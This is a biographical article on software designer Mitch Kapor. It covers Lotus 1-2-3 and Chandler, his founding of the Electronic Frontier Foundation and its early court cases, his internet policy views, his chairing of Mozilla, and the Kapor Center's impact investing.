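# Mitch Kapor: His Work and Public Views

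## Designing software: Lotus 1-2-3 and Chandler

Mitchell (Mitch) Kapor is an American software designer, entrepreneur and investor, born in Brooklyn, New York, in 1950. He co-founded Lotus Development in 1982 and designed its spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, which brought the IBM PC into ordinary offices. He left Lotus in 1986 and co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, in 1990. He started the Open Source Applications Foundation in 2001. In 2002 he bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, judges converse by text with a machine and with people and try to identify the machine. In 2003 he became the first chair of the Mozilla Foundation, the organization behind the Firefox web browser. He and his wife, Freada Kapor Klein, also built an investment firm, Kapor Capital, and a philanthropy, the Kapor Center.

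### From Yale to VisiCalc

Kapor entered Yale at 16 and graduated in 1971 with a major he had assembled himself from psychology, linguistics and computer science. Computer History Museum's *Mitchell Kapor* lists the degree as psychology, while IEEE Computer Society's *Mitchell (Mitch) Kapor* (1995) lists it as cybernetics. He later explained in e-Literate's *Interview with Mitch Kapor* that "cybernetics" was his attempt at a cognitive science major before that field existed. By his own account, reprinted in De Programmatica Ipsum's *Mitch Kapor*, he spent most of his time at the campus radio station and barely scraped through, though he liked his one programming course. He earned a master's degree in psychology in 1978.

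That July he bought an Apple II. He recalled that greater Boston had perhaps fifty Apple owners at the time and that there was almost no software for them. In 1979 he began a master's degree at MIT's Sloan School of Management but dropped out, finishing it in 2025. Meanwhile he was selling Tiny Troll, a home-computer counterpart to TROLL, a mainframe system for economic modelling. According to Abort Retry Fail's *The History of Lotus*, Tiny Troll could fit a regression with up to nine explanatory variables and plot the result on screen. Benjamin Rosen, who later invested in Lotus, praised the program in his electronics newsletter in October 1979.

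Tiny Troll also got Kapor into the spreadsheet business. Personal Software, a publisher later renamed VisiCorp, was selling VisiCalc, the first electronic spreadsheet for personal computers. It contracted Kapor to turn Tiny Troll into two companion programs, VisiPlot for drawing graphs and VisiTrend for analysing trends. He also worked there as a product manager, then left in 1981 and sold the company his rights. smoliva.blog's *Computer Chronicles Revisited 86* puts the buyout at $1.8 million. Kapor himself told Mamis and Pearlstein (1987), in *"1-2-3" Creator Mitch Kapor*, that he made about $600,000 from the two programs after taxes and put half of it into Lotus. He said he started a company because he could find no publisher he thought he could do business with.

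### What a spreadsheet does, and what VisiCalc lacked

A spreadsheet is a program that holds numbers and formulas in a grid and recalculates the results when an entry changes. A shopkeeper might plan a month's trade in five cells of column A, using three for numbers and two for formulas that refer to other cells.

| Cell | Meaning | What the user types | Result | Result after changing the price to 22 |
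|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Price | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| A2 | Units sold | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| A3 | Sales | A1 × A2 | 3,000 | 3,300 |
| A4 | Costs | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| A5 | Profit | A3 − A4 | 1,200 | 1,500 |

When the shopkeeper types one new number, the program recalculates sales and profit. This saves only a few seconds with five cells, but in a budget with several hundred cells it saves an afternoon, and people start asking "what if" questions they would never have bothered with on paper.

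Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston of Software Arts built VisiCalc for the Apple II in 1979. It was the first killer application, a program so useful that people buy a computer to run it. In August 1981 IBM released its PC, which could take much more memory, but the PC version of VisiCalc made little use of it. Customers "wanted to build large spreadsheets and they couldn't", Kapor recalled in The Register's *Lotus 1-2-3 turns 30* (2013). He also found the program hard to use. Smaller annoyances included the original VisiCalc's requirement that every column have the same width. Software Arts and Personal Software might have fixed these problems, but they were busy fighting each other over VisiCalc. Dan Fylstra of Personal Software discussed the dispute with the historian Thomas Haigh (2004).

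### Making 1-2-3

Kapor designed 1-2-3 but did not program it. Jonathan Sachs wrote nearly all of the first version, and Martin Campbell-Kelly's *An Interview with Jonathan Sachs* (2004) gives the fullest account of how he did it. Sachs, an MIT mathematics graduate, had already written an imitation of VisiCalc for minicomputers, working only from its manual, and then rewritten it in a higher-level language. When his partnership with another programmer broke down in 1981, he went to see Kapor. He thought it was a long shot, but Kapor would at least pay him to keep working on what interested him. They experimented with a prototype on an Apple II until one of the first IBM PCs arrived at their basement office in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After a short discussion, they chose it as their machine.

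Kapor and Sachs founded Lotus Development in 1982 with Kapor's own money and about $5 million from investors. The company showed Lotus 1-2-3 at Comdex, a computer trade fair, in November 1982 and put it on sale on 26 January 1983. Some accounts give autumn 1982 as the release date, probably because of the Comdex showing.

Kapor worked mainly on the user interface. 1-2-3 used what Sachs called the moving cursor menu, which Kapor had invented for VisiPlot. When the user pressed the slash key, a row of command words appeared. Moving the cursor along the row highlighted each word and displayed a longer line explaining it. Experienced users could type a command's first letter instead, so every command in a menu needed a different initial. Graph and Global both began with G, and resolving that conflict took many meetings. Beginners could read the menu while experts typed the same commands from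 memory. The package also included a tutorial and on-screen help. Sachs could no longer say whether he or Kapor had thought of many of the smaller features.

Sachs made the program fast. He compiled one module from C and compared it with a version he had written by hand in assembly language, the processor's own instructions in readable form. The compiled version was about five times worse in size and speed. So he wrote the whole program in assembly, which is much more laborious. The printout was eight to ten inches high, but the program was only about 85 kilobytes. He also bypassed the PC's built-in routines for putting characters on the screen. A spreadsheet repaints the whole screen every time the user scrolls, and by writing directly to the screen's memory, Sachs could update a character in microseconds.

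This shortcut tied 1-2-3 to IBM's exact hardware. Sachs soon separated out the machine-dependent parts so that Lotus could adapt the program to other computers. But makers of IBM clones had an incentive to copy the hardware closely, and running 1-2-3 became a standard test of a clone's compatibility.

Recalculation was the other source of speed. If the shopkeeper had put the profit formula in the first row, above the sales figure it depends on, a program working down the column would have subtracted costs from the old sales figure. It would have kept showing 1,200 until the user recalculated a second time. 1-2-3 worked out which cells depended on which and calculated each cell after the ones it depended on, an approach called natural order. At the Computer History Museum's *PC Software Workshop* (2004), a recorded discussion among former Lotus staff, a colleague credited Sachs with doing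 this first. Sachs corrected him, saying that others had done it before and that he had had no idea how to do it. Lotus hired Rick Ross, whose doctoral thesis dealt with how the language LISP reclaims unused memory. Ross saw that recalculation had the same structure as that problem and adapted his algorithm for Sachs to use.

The "3" in the name was supposed to be a word processor. Sachs had spent a few weeks on one and was getting bogged down when a rival, Context MBA, appeared with a database among its functions. He saw at once that a database would be easier to write and would fit a spreadsheet better, and he talked Kapor into the change. The database was modest, a way to treat a block of cells as a list to sort and search. Most buyers used the spreadsheet, sometimes the graphs, and rarely the database as a database. Still, because all three were in one program, a user could change a number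 and see the new graph without moving data between programs.

How Kapor and Sachs decided what to leave out may matter as much as any of this. Each week Sachs brought in a new working version, and the staff used it and phoned him about the faults, which he fixed before adding anything else. Halfway through the project he began using 1-2-3 itself to keep the list of features still to be written. He gave each one a priority and an estimate in days, then sorted the list and compared it with the release date to see what to cut. He allowed no new features in the last three months. The last serious bug surfaced at the very end of that period. Finding it before release mattered because Lotus had no way to send out a correction over a network.

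### Success, and Kapor's departure

Kapor had forecast first-year sales of $3 million to $4 million, based on the size of VisiCalc's publisher. Lotus took about $3 million in orders at Comdex alone, before the program was on sale, and its 1983 sales came to $53 million, more than ten times his forecast. "We had no idea", he told The Register. A forecast of $1 million also circulates, but Kapor's own range is the better guide, and Abort Retry Fail's figure of around $4 million agrees with it.

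People bought the IBM PC to run 1-2-3, just as they had bought the Apple II to run VisiCalc. In *VisiCorp History*, a former VisiCorp marketing head credits the program's success to Kapor's design, Sachs's code, and a marketing budget that was enormous for its day. Lotus spent nearly a million dollars on its campaign, advertised in the *Wall Street Journal* and on television, and sent people to train dealers.

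In 1983 Lotus was bigger than Microsoft, as Glenn Rifkin (2024) notes. It went public that October and roughly tripled its sales in 1984, to about $157 million. The staff grew from about 20 to over 700 in two years. Sachs said nobody can imagine growth of 100 percent every six months without having lived through it. Lotus hired experienced programmers in a hurry, but many of them were not very good, and they drove away some of the good ones.

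Meanwhile the company stopped work on 1-2-3 and put everyone on a successor, Symphony (1984), reasoning, as Sachs put it, that if three functions were good, five were better. Management expected nearly every 1-2-3 customer to switch, but only about one in ten did. Symphony could not run the macros (stored sequences of keystrokes) that customers had built in 1-2-3, and its menus had so many layers that Sachs lost his enthusiasm for the project. Symphony still did well in Europe, and Kapor said its second release grossed some $60 million. He was proud of that as an executive, but as a designer he kept seeing the flaws. He called Jazz, a similar package released for the Apple Macintosh in 1985, "a bomb".

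Jim Manzi became president of Lotus in October 1984 and chief executive in 1985 or 1986, depending on the account. Kapor tried running a division under him, then moved his office in with the developers, and left in the summer of 1986. He said of his departure, "I did not jump, nor was I pushed." He told Mamis and Pearlstein that he was good with two or three people in a room and in front of a thousand, but bad at everything in between, where a manager has to let others do the work and nudge them. He said he was also too much of a perfectionist for a big company. Lotus offered him a design role without management duties, but he turned it down because he expected that if he came back with a product he loved, the sales manager would reasonably ask whether it would reduce sales of the current one. In a 1993 interview he said that he felt responsible for the whole thing and couldn't sleep.

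Kapor told Marc Weber in *Interview with Freada Kapor Klein and Mitch Kapor* (2022) that Lotus made every manager listen in on customer support calls, a remedy for the distance between managers and users. He said the managers hated it.

1-2-3 remained the leading spreadsheet for a few years after Kapor left. Lotus then had a team of about 50 rewrite it in C, planning to finish in early 1988, but did not ship the new version until late 1989. It also backed OS/2, an IBM operating system that few people adopted, while Microsoft's Excel became the leading spreadsheet on Windows. IBM made a hostile offer of $3.3 billion for Lotus in June 1995 and acquired the company. Much of Lotus's appeal by then was Lotus Notes, a system for sharing documents and messages that Ray Ozzie's company had developed with Lotus's money.

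### Agenda and ON Technology

Kapor's last design at Lotus was Agenda, which the IEEE Computer Society dates to 1986. It was a personal information manager, a program for notes, tasks and appointments. Instead of filling in a form, the user typed a short note in any wording and then sorted it into one or more categories. Agenda is probably the product Kapor had in mind when he said in January 1987 that a coming release might put him among those who had "done it twice". In 1987 he founded ON Technology to design programs that would make computers easier to use. Neither venture came close to the success of 1-2-3, though he returned to the idea behind Agenda fifteen years later.

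### Chandler

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and redistribute. By 2001 programmers and server administrators used a great deal of it, but office workers used very little. Kapor founded the Open Source Applications Foundation that year to change that. In its published principles, the foundation promised "application software of uncompromising quality" and said it would prove that open source could serve ordinary consumers. It also aimed to support Windows, Mac OS and Linux equally and to pay special attention to small groups, whose needs it thought other software neglected. Kapor provided most of the money. The Andrew W. Mellon Foundation and the Common Solutions Group, an association of universities, gave sizable grants.

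The foundation's main project was Chandler, a personal information manager in the tradition of Agenda. Office programs usually keep messages and appointments separate, but in Chandler one item could be several things at once. A user could mark an e-mail about a meeting as a task, give it a date and find it in the calendar, without copying anything. Colleagues could share a collection of such items and edit it together. The early plan was for their computers to exchange data directly, with no server to maintain, but the finished system used a server called Chandler Hub.

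Chandler took a very long time to develop. The journalist Scott Rosenberg spent time inside the foundation and published *Dreaming in Code* in 2007. The subtitle lists two dozen programmers, three years and 4,732 bugs, and the program was still unfinished when the book came out. That autumn reviewers tried a preview, and some asked whether it might replace Microsoft Outlook. In January 2008 Kapor left the board and ended his involvement, though he provided some money for the transition. Version 1.0 came out that August and the last update on 30 July 2009, but Chandler never attracted a large number of users.

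A common explanation for Chandler's problems is feature creep, meaning that the project started out too ambitious and kept growing. This is plausible because its principles included a new way of organizing information, sharing, and support for three operating systems, with a level of polish that open-source projects had rarely achieved. Symphony had failed in a similar way. Rosenberg, the writer who observed the project, is more forgiving. He places Chandler in a long history of late software, which makes it look fairly normal, and draws on *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks's classic book on why adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

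Others blame the management, and Kapor's earlier career offers some evidence for this. 1-2-3 had investors, a release date and a sorted list that showed what to cut. It also had Sachs, who says he raised objections to Kapor's ideas. On later projects, Sachs told Campbell-Kelly, Kapor "was sort of a god and nobody ever pushed back on him". Kapor had noticed the same thing at Lotus, where he disliked seeing people "take temporary leave of their senses because they wanted to agree with me". At the foundation, he was the founder, the main funder and the source of the vision. But Sachs was speaking generally and had not worked on Chandler, so this is suggestive at best.

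Timing also hurt Chandler. Google released its free web calendar in 2006, and by the time Chandler was ready, many of its intended users could already share a calendar from any browser. This explains why few people wanted Chandler in 2008, but not why it wasn't ready in 2004.

Perhaps the plainest difference is what each team knew when it began. Kapor and Sachs set out to improve on a product that was already selling, they were writing for a single machine, and Sachs had written several spreadsheets before 1-2-3. Chandler's programmers had Agenda as an inspiration, but no successful program to copy and correct. They had to work out what they were building while they built it, and Kapor's money let them do so for years.

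## Institutions for an open internet: the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla

Kapor had spent his Lotus money on a public cause before Chandler. In 1990, four years after leaving Lotus, he and John Perry Barlow founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) to defend civil liberties in digital communication. Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist who lived in Wyoming, had met Kapor that February when he interviewed him for a computer magazine.

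### The FBI and the Apple disk

Someone using the name NuPrometheus League had copied a small piece of the Macintosh's source code and mailed it to people in the computer business, including Kapor. He told Gans and Goffman (1990), in *Mitch Kapor & John Barlow Interview*, that he put the unlabelled disk in a drawer because he was afraid of viruses. When he later tried it on a spare machine, he saw an icon labelled as Apple source code and took it for a trick to make him open it. He looked properly only after the theft reached the newspapers, then called his lawyer and sent the disk back to Apple. The FBI called him some months later.

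Barlow had attended a hackers' conference, though he had received no disk. On 1 May 1990 an FBI agent who normally investigated livestock theft drove a hundred miles to question him. Barlow (1990) wrote in his history of EFF that he spent three hours explaining to the agent what the crime might have been. He posted an account of the visit on the WELL, an online discussion service that Kapor also used. Kapor had filed his own experience under "General Inexplicability" until he read Barlow's post. A few days later, while flying to San Francisco in his private plane, Kapor called Barlow from somewhere over South Dakota to ask if he could drop in.

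Kapor and Barlow spent the afternoon talking about a worse problem than the Apple disk, the Secret Service's raids on young hackers. The agency shared responsibility for investigating computer crime. In one operation, Sundevil, it took more than 40 computers and 23,000 disks from teenagers in 14 cities. Kapor gave Barlow the number of Harvey Silverglate, a civil-liberties lawyer, and offered to pay the legal bills.

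After the *Washington Post* reported on this, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak offered to match Kapor's contributions. John Gilmore, an early employee of Sun Microsystems, e-mailed to offer a six-figure sum. EFF now counts both men as co-founders. According to Barlow, they joined a plan that he and Kapor had already made. But Gilmore later served as a director for decades and gave much more money.

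Kapor and Barlow announced the foundation in Washington on 10 July 1990, together with a $275,000 grant to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an older group, for work on civil liberties. In their founding statement, Kapor and Barlow (1990) admitted that they had first meant only to hire some good constitutional lawyers and then return to their private work. They had since decided that the raids were a symptom of two wider problems. Officials and most citizens did not understand computer networks, and the networks were too hard for ordinary people to use. EFF would therefore also educate policymakers and encourage the development of easier tools. The second aim sounds like Kapor, who had also complained that VisiCalc was too hard to use. At an EFF reception in Silicon Valley that July, which Gans and Goffman describe, he said that the frontier needed "the equivalent of railroads"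 so that ordinary people could settle there.

Some of the press thought Kapor was defending criminals, and *Business Week* called him naive. EFF's first success came within weeks. Prosecutors had charged Craig Neidorf, the young publisher of an electronic magazine called *Phrack*, over a BellSouth document about the administration of 911 calls. He faced up to 60 years in prison. EFF found his lawyer an expert witness who helped show that the document's contents were legally available, and the government dropped the case after four days of trial.

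### Steve Jackson Games v. United States Secret Service

The same BellSouth document led the Secret Service to Steve Jackson Games, a publisher of role-playing games in Austin, Texas. *Judge's Decision in SJ Games vs. Secret Service*, by Judge Sam Sparks of the US District Court for the Western District of Texas, explains the connection. An employee, Loyd Blankenship, had put the document on his home bulletin board, a computer that people dialled into to post messages and exchange mail. He also helped run the company's own board, Illuminati, and so might have been able to hide or delete evidence there. Illuminati's greeting described it as the home of "the world's oldest and largest secret conspiracy". Sparks thought the agent in charge, Timothy Foley, had probably taken this joke as a sign that the board was for hackers.

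On 1 March 1990 agents took three computers and more than 300 disks from the company. The seized material included its business records and the draft and backups of *GURPS Cyberpunk*, a rule book that was days or weeks from publication. Illuminati had 365 users, and its disk held 162 unread private messages. The agents had brought experts who could have copied everything within hours, but the Secret Service kept most of the material until late June. Eight employees lost their jobs. Nobody ever suspected Jackson or his company of a crime, and Blankenship was never charged.

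Jackson, his company and three Illuminati users sued in May 1991 with EFF's backing. Jackson said in press releases after the verdict that EFF had made the suit possible. By the trial in January 1993, the case rested on three federal provisions.

| Law | What it forbids | Decision of 12 March 1993 | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Protection Act of 1980 | Searching for or seizing the drafts of a publisher who is not a suspect | Violated | $51,040 to the company |
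| Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, on stored messages | Obtaining stored messages without following set procedures | Violated | $1,000 to each plaintiff |
| The same Act, on interception | Intercepting messages without a wiretap order | Not violated | None |

Congress had passed the first law after police searched a student newspaper's offices at Stanford. In most cases, it requires investigators to subpoena a publisher's work instead of seizing it. Foley was a lawyer but had never heard of it. Sparks held the government liable mainly for what it did from 2 March, when Foley knew the company was a publisher and still refused to return or copy the files. Sparks wrote that the agents would probably not have broken this law if they had taken only the BellSouth document and any code-breaking material.

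Sparks found that the Secret Service had read all of the e-mail and deleted some of it, though the agency denied this. But he ruled that this was not interception. An earlier case had held that police who replay a seized tape have not intercepted the conversation on it, because they were not listening when it took place. Sparks applied the same reasoning to e-mail stored on a disk.

The plaintiffs appealed on this point and lost. They argued that seizing a message before it arrives counts as intercepting it, which is how most people would use the word. Barksdale (1994), in *Fifth Circuit Opinion On Appeal*, relied instead on the definitions in the Act. Congress had included stored messages when it defined communications containing the human voice, but not when it defined electronic ones. A recorded voice message therefore had stronger protection than an unread e-mail. Agents needed only an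 ordinary search warrant to seize the e-mail, and were not bound by the wiretap rules that limit time and require agents to avoid irrelevant conversations.

The court ruled on neither of the goals Kapor had named in 1991, which were to establish when a seizure of electronic media is unreasonable and to establish that the First Amendment applies to the new medium. Jackson's lawyer, Kennedy, explained in *Steve Jackson Games v. US Secret Service* (1993) that nobody can sue a federal agency for damages over a constitutional violation. A plaintiff has to sue the individual officials, who can claim immunity and appeal at once if they lose that claim. This would have delayed the trial by more than a year, so the plaintiffs dropped the constitutional claims in December 1992. Sparks also rejected their challenge to the warrant, though he called its preparation "simply sloppy", a much milder criticism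 than Kapor's published view that the search had violated the Fourth Amendment.

Kennedy still thought the case a significant victory because it gave publishers and bulletin-board users rights they could enforce against the government. The case left open whether the 1980 law covers someone who publishes only online, although he thought it should. The government also had to pay about $252,000 in legal fees and costs, roughly five times the company's damages and probably a stronger deterrent to another such raid.

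### The network Kapor wanted

Kapor's policy argument started from the problem of classifying computer networks. In *Civil Liberties in Cyberspace* (1991), published in *Scientific American*, he noted that networks resembled newspapers, telephones and broadcasters in different ways, and that American law treated each of these differently. He proposed treating the underlying lines as a carrier, like a railroad or a telephone company, and the services on top as "nodes", each with its own character and rules. A carrier would have to take everyone's traffic without changing or favouring any of it, and in return the law would protect it from libel or obscenity suits. A node's operator could steer the discussion as an editor does, but nobody could expect him to check every message. Users who disliked one node could find hundreds of others.

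Kapor accepted the usual exceptions to free speech for fraud, libel and criminal conspiracy, and thought that releasing a virus was better treated as an act than as speech. He also wanted hackers held accountable for their offences, with penalties that distinguished exploring from stealing. EFF had already sought such a distinction in Massachusetts, where it persuaded the governor not to sign a computer-crime bill and helped draft one that separated trespass from malice.

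His second article, *Where Is the Digital Highway Really Heading?* (1993), in *Wired*, was about engineering. Cable and telephone companies were planning to bring high-capacity networks into homes, mainly to sell films. Kapor wanted these networks to be "Jeffersonian", meaning decentralized and open to everyone to speak as well as listen. He asked for public technical specifications so that small developers could build equipment and services.

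One was switching, which lets a line carry whatever the person at the end of it asks for, as on the telephone. A cable system of the time instead sent every programme to every house at once, so the operator had to choose what filled a limited number of channels. Adding channels did not help much. An experimental system in Queens, New York, had 150 channels and used about half of them to show a handful of films at staggered starting times.

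The other was capacity in both directions. Kapor wanted each home to be able to send at least one compressed video signal, about 1.5 megabits per second. Amateurs could already produce video with cheap cameras and desktop editing, and distribution was the remaining obstacle.

Kapor's best evidence that design affects freedom was Prodigy, an online service owned by IBM and Sears. Its engineers expected customers to read standard pages, such as airline schedules and shopping catalogues, so when one subscriber requested a page, a nearby computer kept a copy for the next. But subscribers preferred writing to each other, and because almost every e-mail is different, stored copies were useless and the network overloaded. Prodigy raised the price of e-mail and tried to restrict it, and its customers revolted. In 1991 Kapor had blamed the dispute on managers who thought they were running a newspaper.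 By 1993 he had an explanation that didn't require anyone to want censorship. The engineers had guessed wrong about what people would do, and the mistake was expensive to undo. He thought openness was easy to build into a network at the start but hard to add later.

Kapor did not want the government to build the network, and hoped that companies would see more profit in an open one. If they did not, he wanted the government to impose a few principles while leaving daily operations alone. This was the weaker part of his argument, as he partly conceded when he wrote that no one yet knew how to guarantee affordable service for everyone once competition replaced the regulated telephone monopoly. EFF's interim answer was ISDN, a way of sending data over existing copper telephone lines at about ten times the speed of a modem. EFF urged Congress to make ISDN available to every home, office and school,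 but it never became common in American homes.

Kapor's bargain for carriers had a mixed history. In 1996 Congress freed online services from most liability for what their users post. Federal regulators imposed a duty not to discriminate on internet providers in 2015, repealed it in 2017 and restored it in 2024, but an appeals court struck it down in January 2025.

Kapor also had a chance to apply his principles as chairman of the Commercial Internet eXchange (CIX). The main American internet backbone belonged to the National Science Foundation, which restricted commercial traffic. In 1991 three commercial providers, including UUNET, in which Kapor invested, set up CIX so that their customers could reach each other without using that backbone. Members paid a flat fee and did not charge one another for traffic. ANS, the company that operated the government backbone and also sold commercial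 service, stayed out, which threatened to divide the commercial internet. In May 1992 Kapor and ANS's president, Al Weis, agreed on a trial connection that ANS could end at any time. This let commercial traffic cross between the two sides, though the arrangement was makeshift and quarrels over fees soon returned.

### EFF in Washington

EFF opened a permanent Washington office in January 1992 under Jerry Berman, who had worked on technology policy at the American Civil Liberties Union. A year later the board decided to close the original office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and move everything to Washington. In its announcement, the board conceded that "an unreasonable share of leadership and work" had fallen on Kapor, and that it had not answered people who thought EFF had lost sight of its purpose.

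In 1994, the FBI wanted a law requiring telephone companies to build their networks so that police could tap them. EFF, which had helped defeat an earlier version, first opposed the bill, then helped rewrite it and supported its passage. The ACLU and most other civil-liberties groups remained opposed. President Clinton signed the bill in October.

*Cyberspace confrontation* (Garfinkel, 1994), in the *Boston Globe*, reported that the critics' case was partly about money. The law provided more than $500 million to pay for the changes, whereas earlier drafts had left telephone companies to recover the cost from customers. Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who had directed the Washington work that EFF paid for with its first grant, said that EFF's objections went away when the telephone companies' objections did. Other critics said that EFF's members expected it to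 fight a bad law even if it was going to lose.

EFF replied that some version of the law was certain to pass, and that sympathetic members of Congress were retiring or losing their seats, so it had to bargain while it could. Its director, Andrew Taubman, said that being effective "means being adults". EFF had kept the internet and other online services out of the law, and had removed a requirement that would have let police start wiretaps remotely without the telephone company's knowledge.

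The 1993 accounts give Rotenberg's charge only limited support. Telecommunications companies gave $155,000, or 15 percent, of about $1.05 million in contributions, while Kapor alone gave $312,546. AT&T and Microsoft gave $75,000 each. Corporate gifts of that size make it fair to worry about a conflict of interest, but the timing Rotenberg pointed to would look the same if EFF had lost its strongest allies and settled for what it could get. The concession on the internet was real but lasted only about a decade, until regulators extended the wiretap law to broadband providers in 2005 over EFF's objections.

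In October 1994 EFF's board decided to give up this kind of bargaining. Berman left and founded the Center for Democracy and Technology, taking the policy staff and several corporate sponsors with him. According to *Changes in the Wind At EFF* (Meeks, 1994), the board fired Berman over his management and wanted to return to the grassroots, even though it thought he had negotiated well. Berman called the firing story "baloney", and Garfinkel heard that Berman felt the board had lost its nerve. That December David Johnson, a computer lawyer, replaced Kapor as chairman. Garfinkel gave no reason, but the 1993 statement suggests that Kapor had taken on too much for some time. He still had enough faith in EFF to name it as the charity for any winnings from the Turing-test bet.

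EFF needed years to recover. Brad Templeton, who became chairman in early 2000, recalled that the staff was then down to "just a handful".

### Mozilla

In 2003 Kapor became chairman of another non-profit, the Mozilla Foundation, which was set up to keep an existing open-source project alive. Netscape, the company behind the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, had lost most of its users to Microsoft's Internet Explorer. In 1998 Netscape published its browser's source code and started the Mozilla project to develop it. AOL bought Netscape the next year and continued to pay most of the engineers. By 2003 Internet Explorer had more than 90 percent of the market, and many web designers tested their pages only on it. This gave Microsoft the kind of control over an interface that Kapor, in *Wired*, had warned against giving cable operators.

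AOL was losing interest in the Mozilla browser project. In May 2003 it settled a lawsuit against Microsoft for $750 million and a seven-year free licence to use Internet Explorer, so it had little reason to keep paying for a competing browser. On 15 July it cut its remaining browser staff, and the Mozilla Foundation launched the same day as the project's independent owner. AOL promised the foundation $2 million over two years and handed over equipment and trademarks. Kapor gave $300,000 and chaired the first board.

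Kapor had also helped Mozilla less visibly, by employing its leader before the project had an organization of its own. Mitchell Baker, a lawyer who had written Mozilla's open-source licence, had led the project since 1999. AOL laid her off in 2001, and she carried on as a volunteer. Kapor's Chandler foundation then gave her a job while she continued to lead Mozilla. She became president of the Mozilla Foundation and ran it day to day.

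Kapor funded Firefox during its development but did not design it. Blake Ross and Dave Hyatt began it in 2002 as an experiment, because they thought Mozilla's main program, which combined a browser with e-mail and other tools, had become bloated. Ben Goodger led the engineering up to version 1.0, released on 9 November 2004. Kapor was also funding Chandler at the time, but unlike Chandler's programmers, the Firefox programmers started with a working browser and removed things from it.

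People downloaded Firefox 100 million times in less than a year. It blocked pop-up windows, opened several pages in tabs, and avoided many of Internet Explorer's security problems. Firefox's share of browser use peaked at about 30 percent around the end of 2009. Microsoft had released no major new version of its browser since 2001. It announced one in February 2005, three months after Firefox 1.0, and shipped it with tabs the following year. Microsoft gave security as its reason, but competition very likely influenced the decision too.

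Firefox also solved the foundation's money problem. Google paid to be the browser's default search engine, and Mozilla's revenue reached about $53 million in 2005. That was far more than the founding gifts from AOL and Kapor, which had mattered because the foundation had no other money at the time. The deal left Mozilla dependent on Google, whose own browser, Chrome, came out in 2008 and overtook Firefox within a few years.

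In 2025 EFF had more than 30,000 members and a staff of over 100. Firefox was down to 2 or 3 percent of worldwide browser use, though search engines were still paying Mozilla roughly half a billion dollars a year.

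## Investing and giving: Kapor Capital and the Kapor Center

After leaving Lotus, Kapor became an angel investor, someone who puts personal money into very young companies. He invested in UUNET, the internet provider that helped set up CIX and went public in 1995. He also backed RealNetworks, which made the first widely used software for streaming sound over the internet, and Linden Lab, which ran Second Life, an online world built by its users. Kapor chaired Linden Lab's board. All three companies suited the network he had described in *Wired*, where ordinary people could send as well as receive. He didn't yet ask whether a company would help poor people, a question he got from his wife, Freada Kapor Klein.

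### Freada Kapor Klein, from Lotus to SMASH

Kapor Klein had worked against sexual harassment since the 1970s, and in 1976 she helped found one of the first American groups devoted to stopping it in the workplace. Lotus hired her in 1984, just after she finished a doctorate in social policy. Her job was to make the company the most progressive employer in the United States.

When Lotus had hardly any staff, Kapor told investors in its original business plan that he wanted to treat people well for its own sake, even if it did nothing for productivity. He reprinted the passage in his MIT master's thesis, *Principles and Practices of Gap-Closing Investing* (Kapor, 2025). Benjamin Rosen invested, though Kapor isn't sure Rosen noticed the passage.

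At Lotus, Kapor Klein set up confidential ways for employees to complain and used anonymous surveys to evaluate managers. She also lectured Kapor about his behaviour. According to Michigan Public's *The Investor Who Took On Uber, And Silicon Valley* (2017), she told him he could make or break an employee's day just with eye contact. In 1987 she left to start a consulting firm that advised companies on bias at work.

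Her work in education began after California voters banned affirmative action in public institutions in 1996. She co-founded the IDEAL Scholars Fund at the University of California, Berkeley, which gave students from underrepresented groups money to replace loans and campus jobs, as well as computers, tutoring and mentors. Kapor wrote that these students reminded him of himself as an awkward boy who had skipped a grade. They led him to believe that talent is evenly distributed but opportunity is not, which he has repeated ever since.

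In 2001 Kapor Klein founded the Level Playing Field Institute. Its best-known program, the Summer Math and Science Honors Academy (SMASH), began in 2004. The program brings high-school students of color to university campuses for three summers of science and mathematics. The institute later renamed itself SMASH, and Kapor sits on its board.

### How the organizations fit together

The Kapor Center is the Oakland home of the couple's related organizations, which moved into a four-storey building there in 2016. Kapor Center's *Who We Are* lists four organizations. The Kapor Foundation, which Kapor set up in the late 1990s, makes grants, does research and works on technology policy. SMASH teaches, Kapor Capital invests in start-ups for profit, and Kapor Center Advocacy campaigns for changes in the law.

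The Foundation also invests in entrepreneurs and funds, so investing and giving are less separate than this list suggests. Another arm, Kapor Center Investments, put $4.5 million into start-ups in 2024, according to Kapor Center (2024). The Foundation's grants include $1 million for technology careers in East Oakland, and it has joined Humanity AI, a $500 million commitment by a group of foundations.

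The Kapors' best-known pledge also combined giving and investing. In August 2015, they promised $40 million over three years in grants and start-up investments to make the technology industry more diverse. The total overstates their giving because it includes investments, which return a profit if they succeed.

### What a start-up must show

Kapor Capital grew out of Kapor's angel investing, and accounts of when it began range from 1999 to about 2009. In the late 2000s, Kapor Klein challenged him to align his investments with his values. According to the firm's impact report (Kapor Capital, 2019), he worried that he would have fewer companies to choose from and might miss the next personal computer or internet. After two years of experiments, the firm committed in 2011 to gap-closing investing, its rule of funding only start-ups whose business narrows gaps in access, opportunity or outcome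 for low-income communities and communities of color.

Kapor Capital invests at the seed stage, when a company has little or no financial record. Founders apply through the firm's website, and all answer the same questions. They do not need a "warm introduction" from somebody its investors already know. Many venture capitalists prefer such introductions, which save time but favour people with the right connections.

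Its investors then ask who benefits from the product, whether the benefit is meaningful and measurable, and whether it will grow as the company grows. The answer can depend on the business model as much as on the technology. In the 2019 report, the firm gave the example of a reading tool. A company that sells the tool at a high price to wealthy families widens the gap between rich and poor children, but it can narrow that gap by selling the tool to a school district for every pupil.

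A start-up that passes must still be a good investment. It needs an idea it can test, a basic working product, some sign that people want it, and a plan for reaching the next round of funding. The firm also judges founders by "distance traveled", meaning how far they have come from where they started, and gives less weight to elite degrees.

### How this differs from choosing founders by background

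Kapor says that people often misunderstand this part of the method and send him companies simply because the founders are people of color. He describes two Black founders who had built a robot bartender for corner shops in poor neighbourhoods to sell mixed drinks. Ben Jealous, a partner at the firm and former president of the NAACP, objected that the last thing Black communities needed was easier access to alcohol, and the firm turned the company down. For the same reason, it rejects many women who want to sell expensive beauty products to affluent customers, and some of them are offended.

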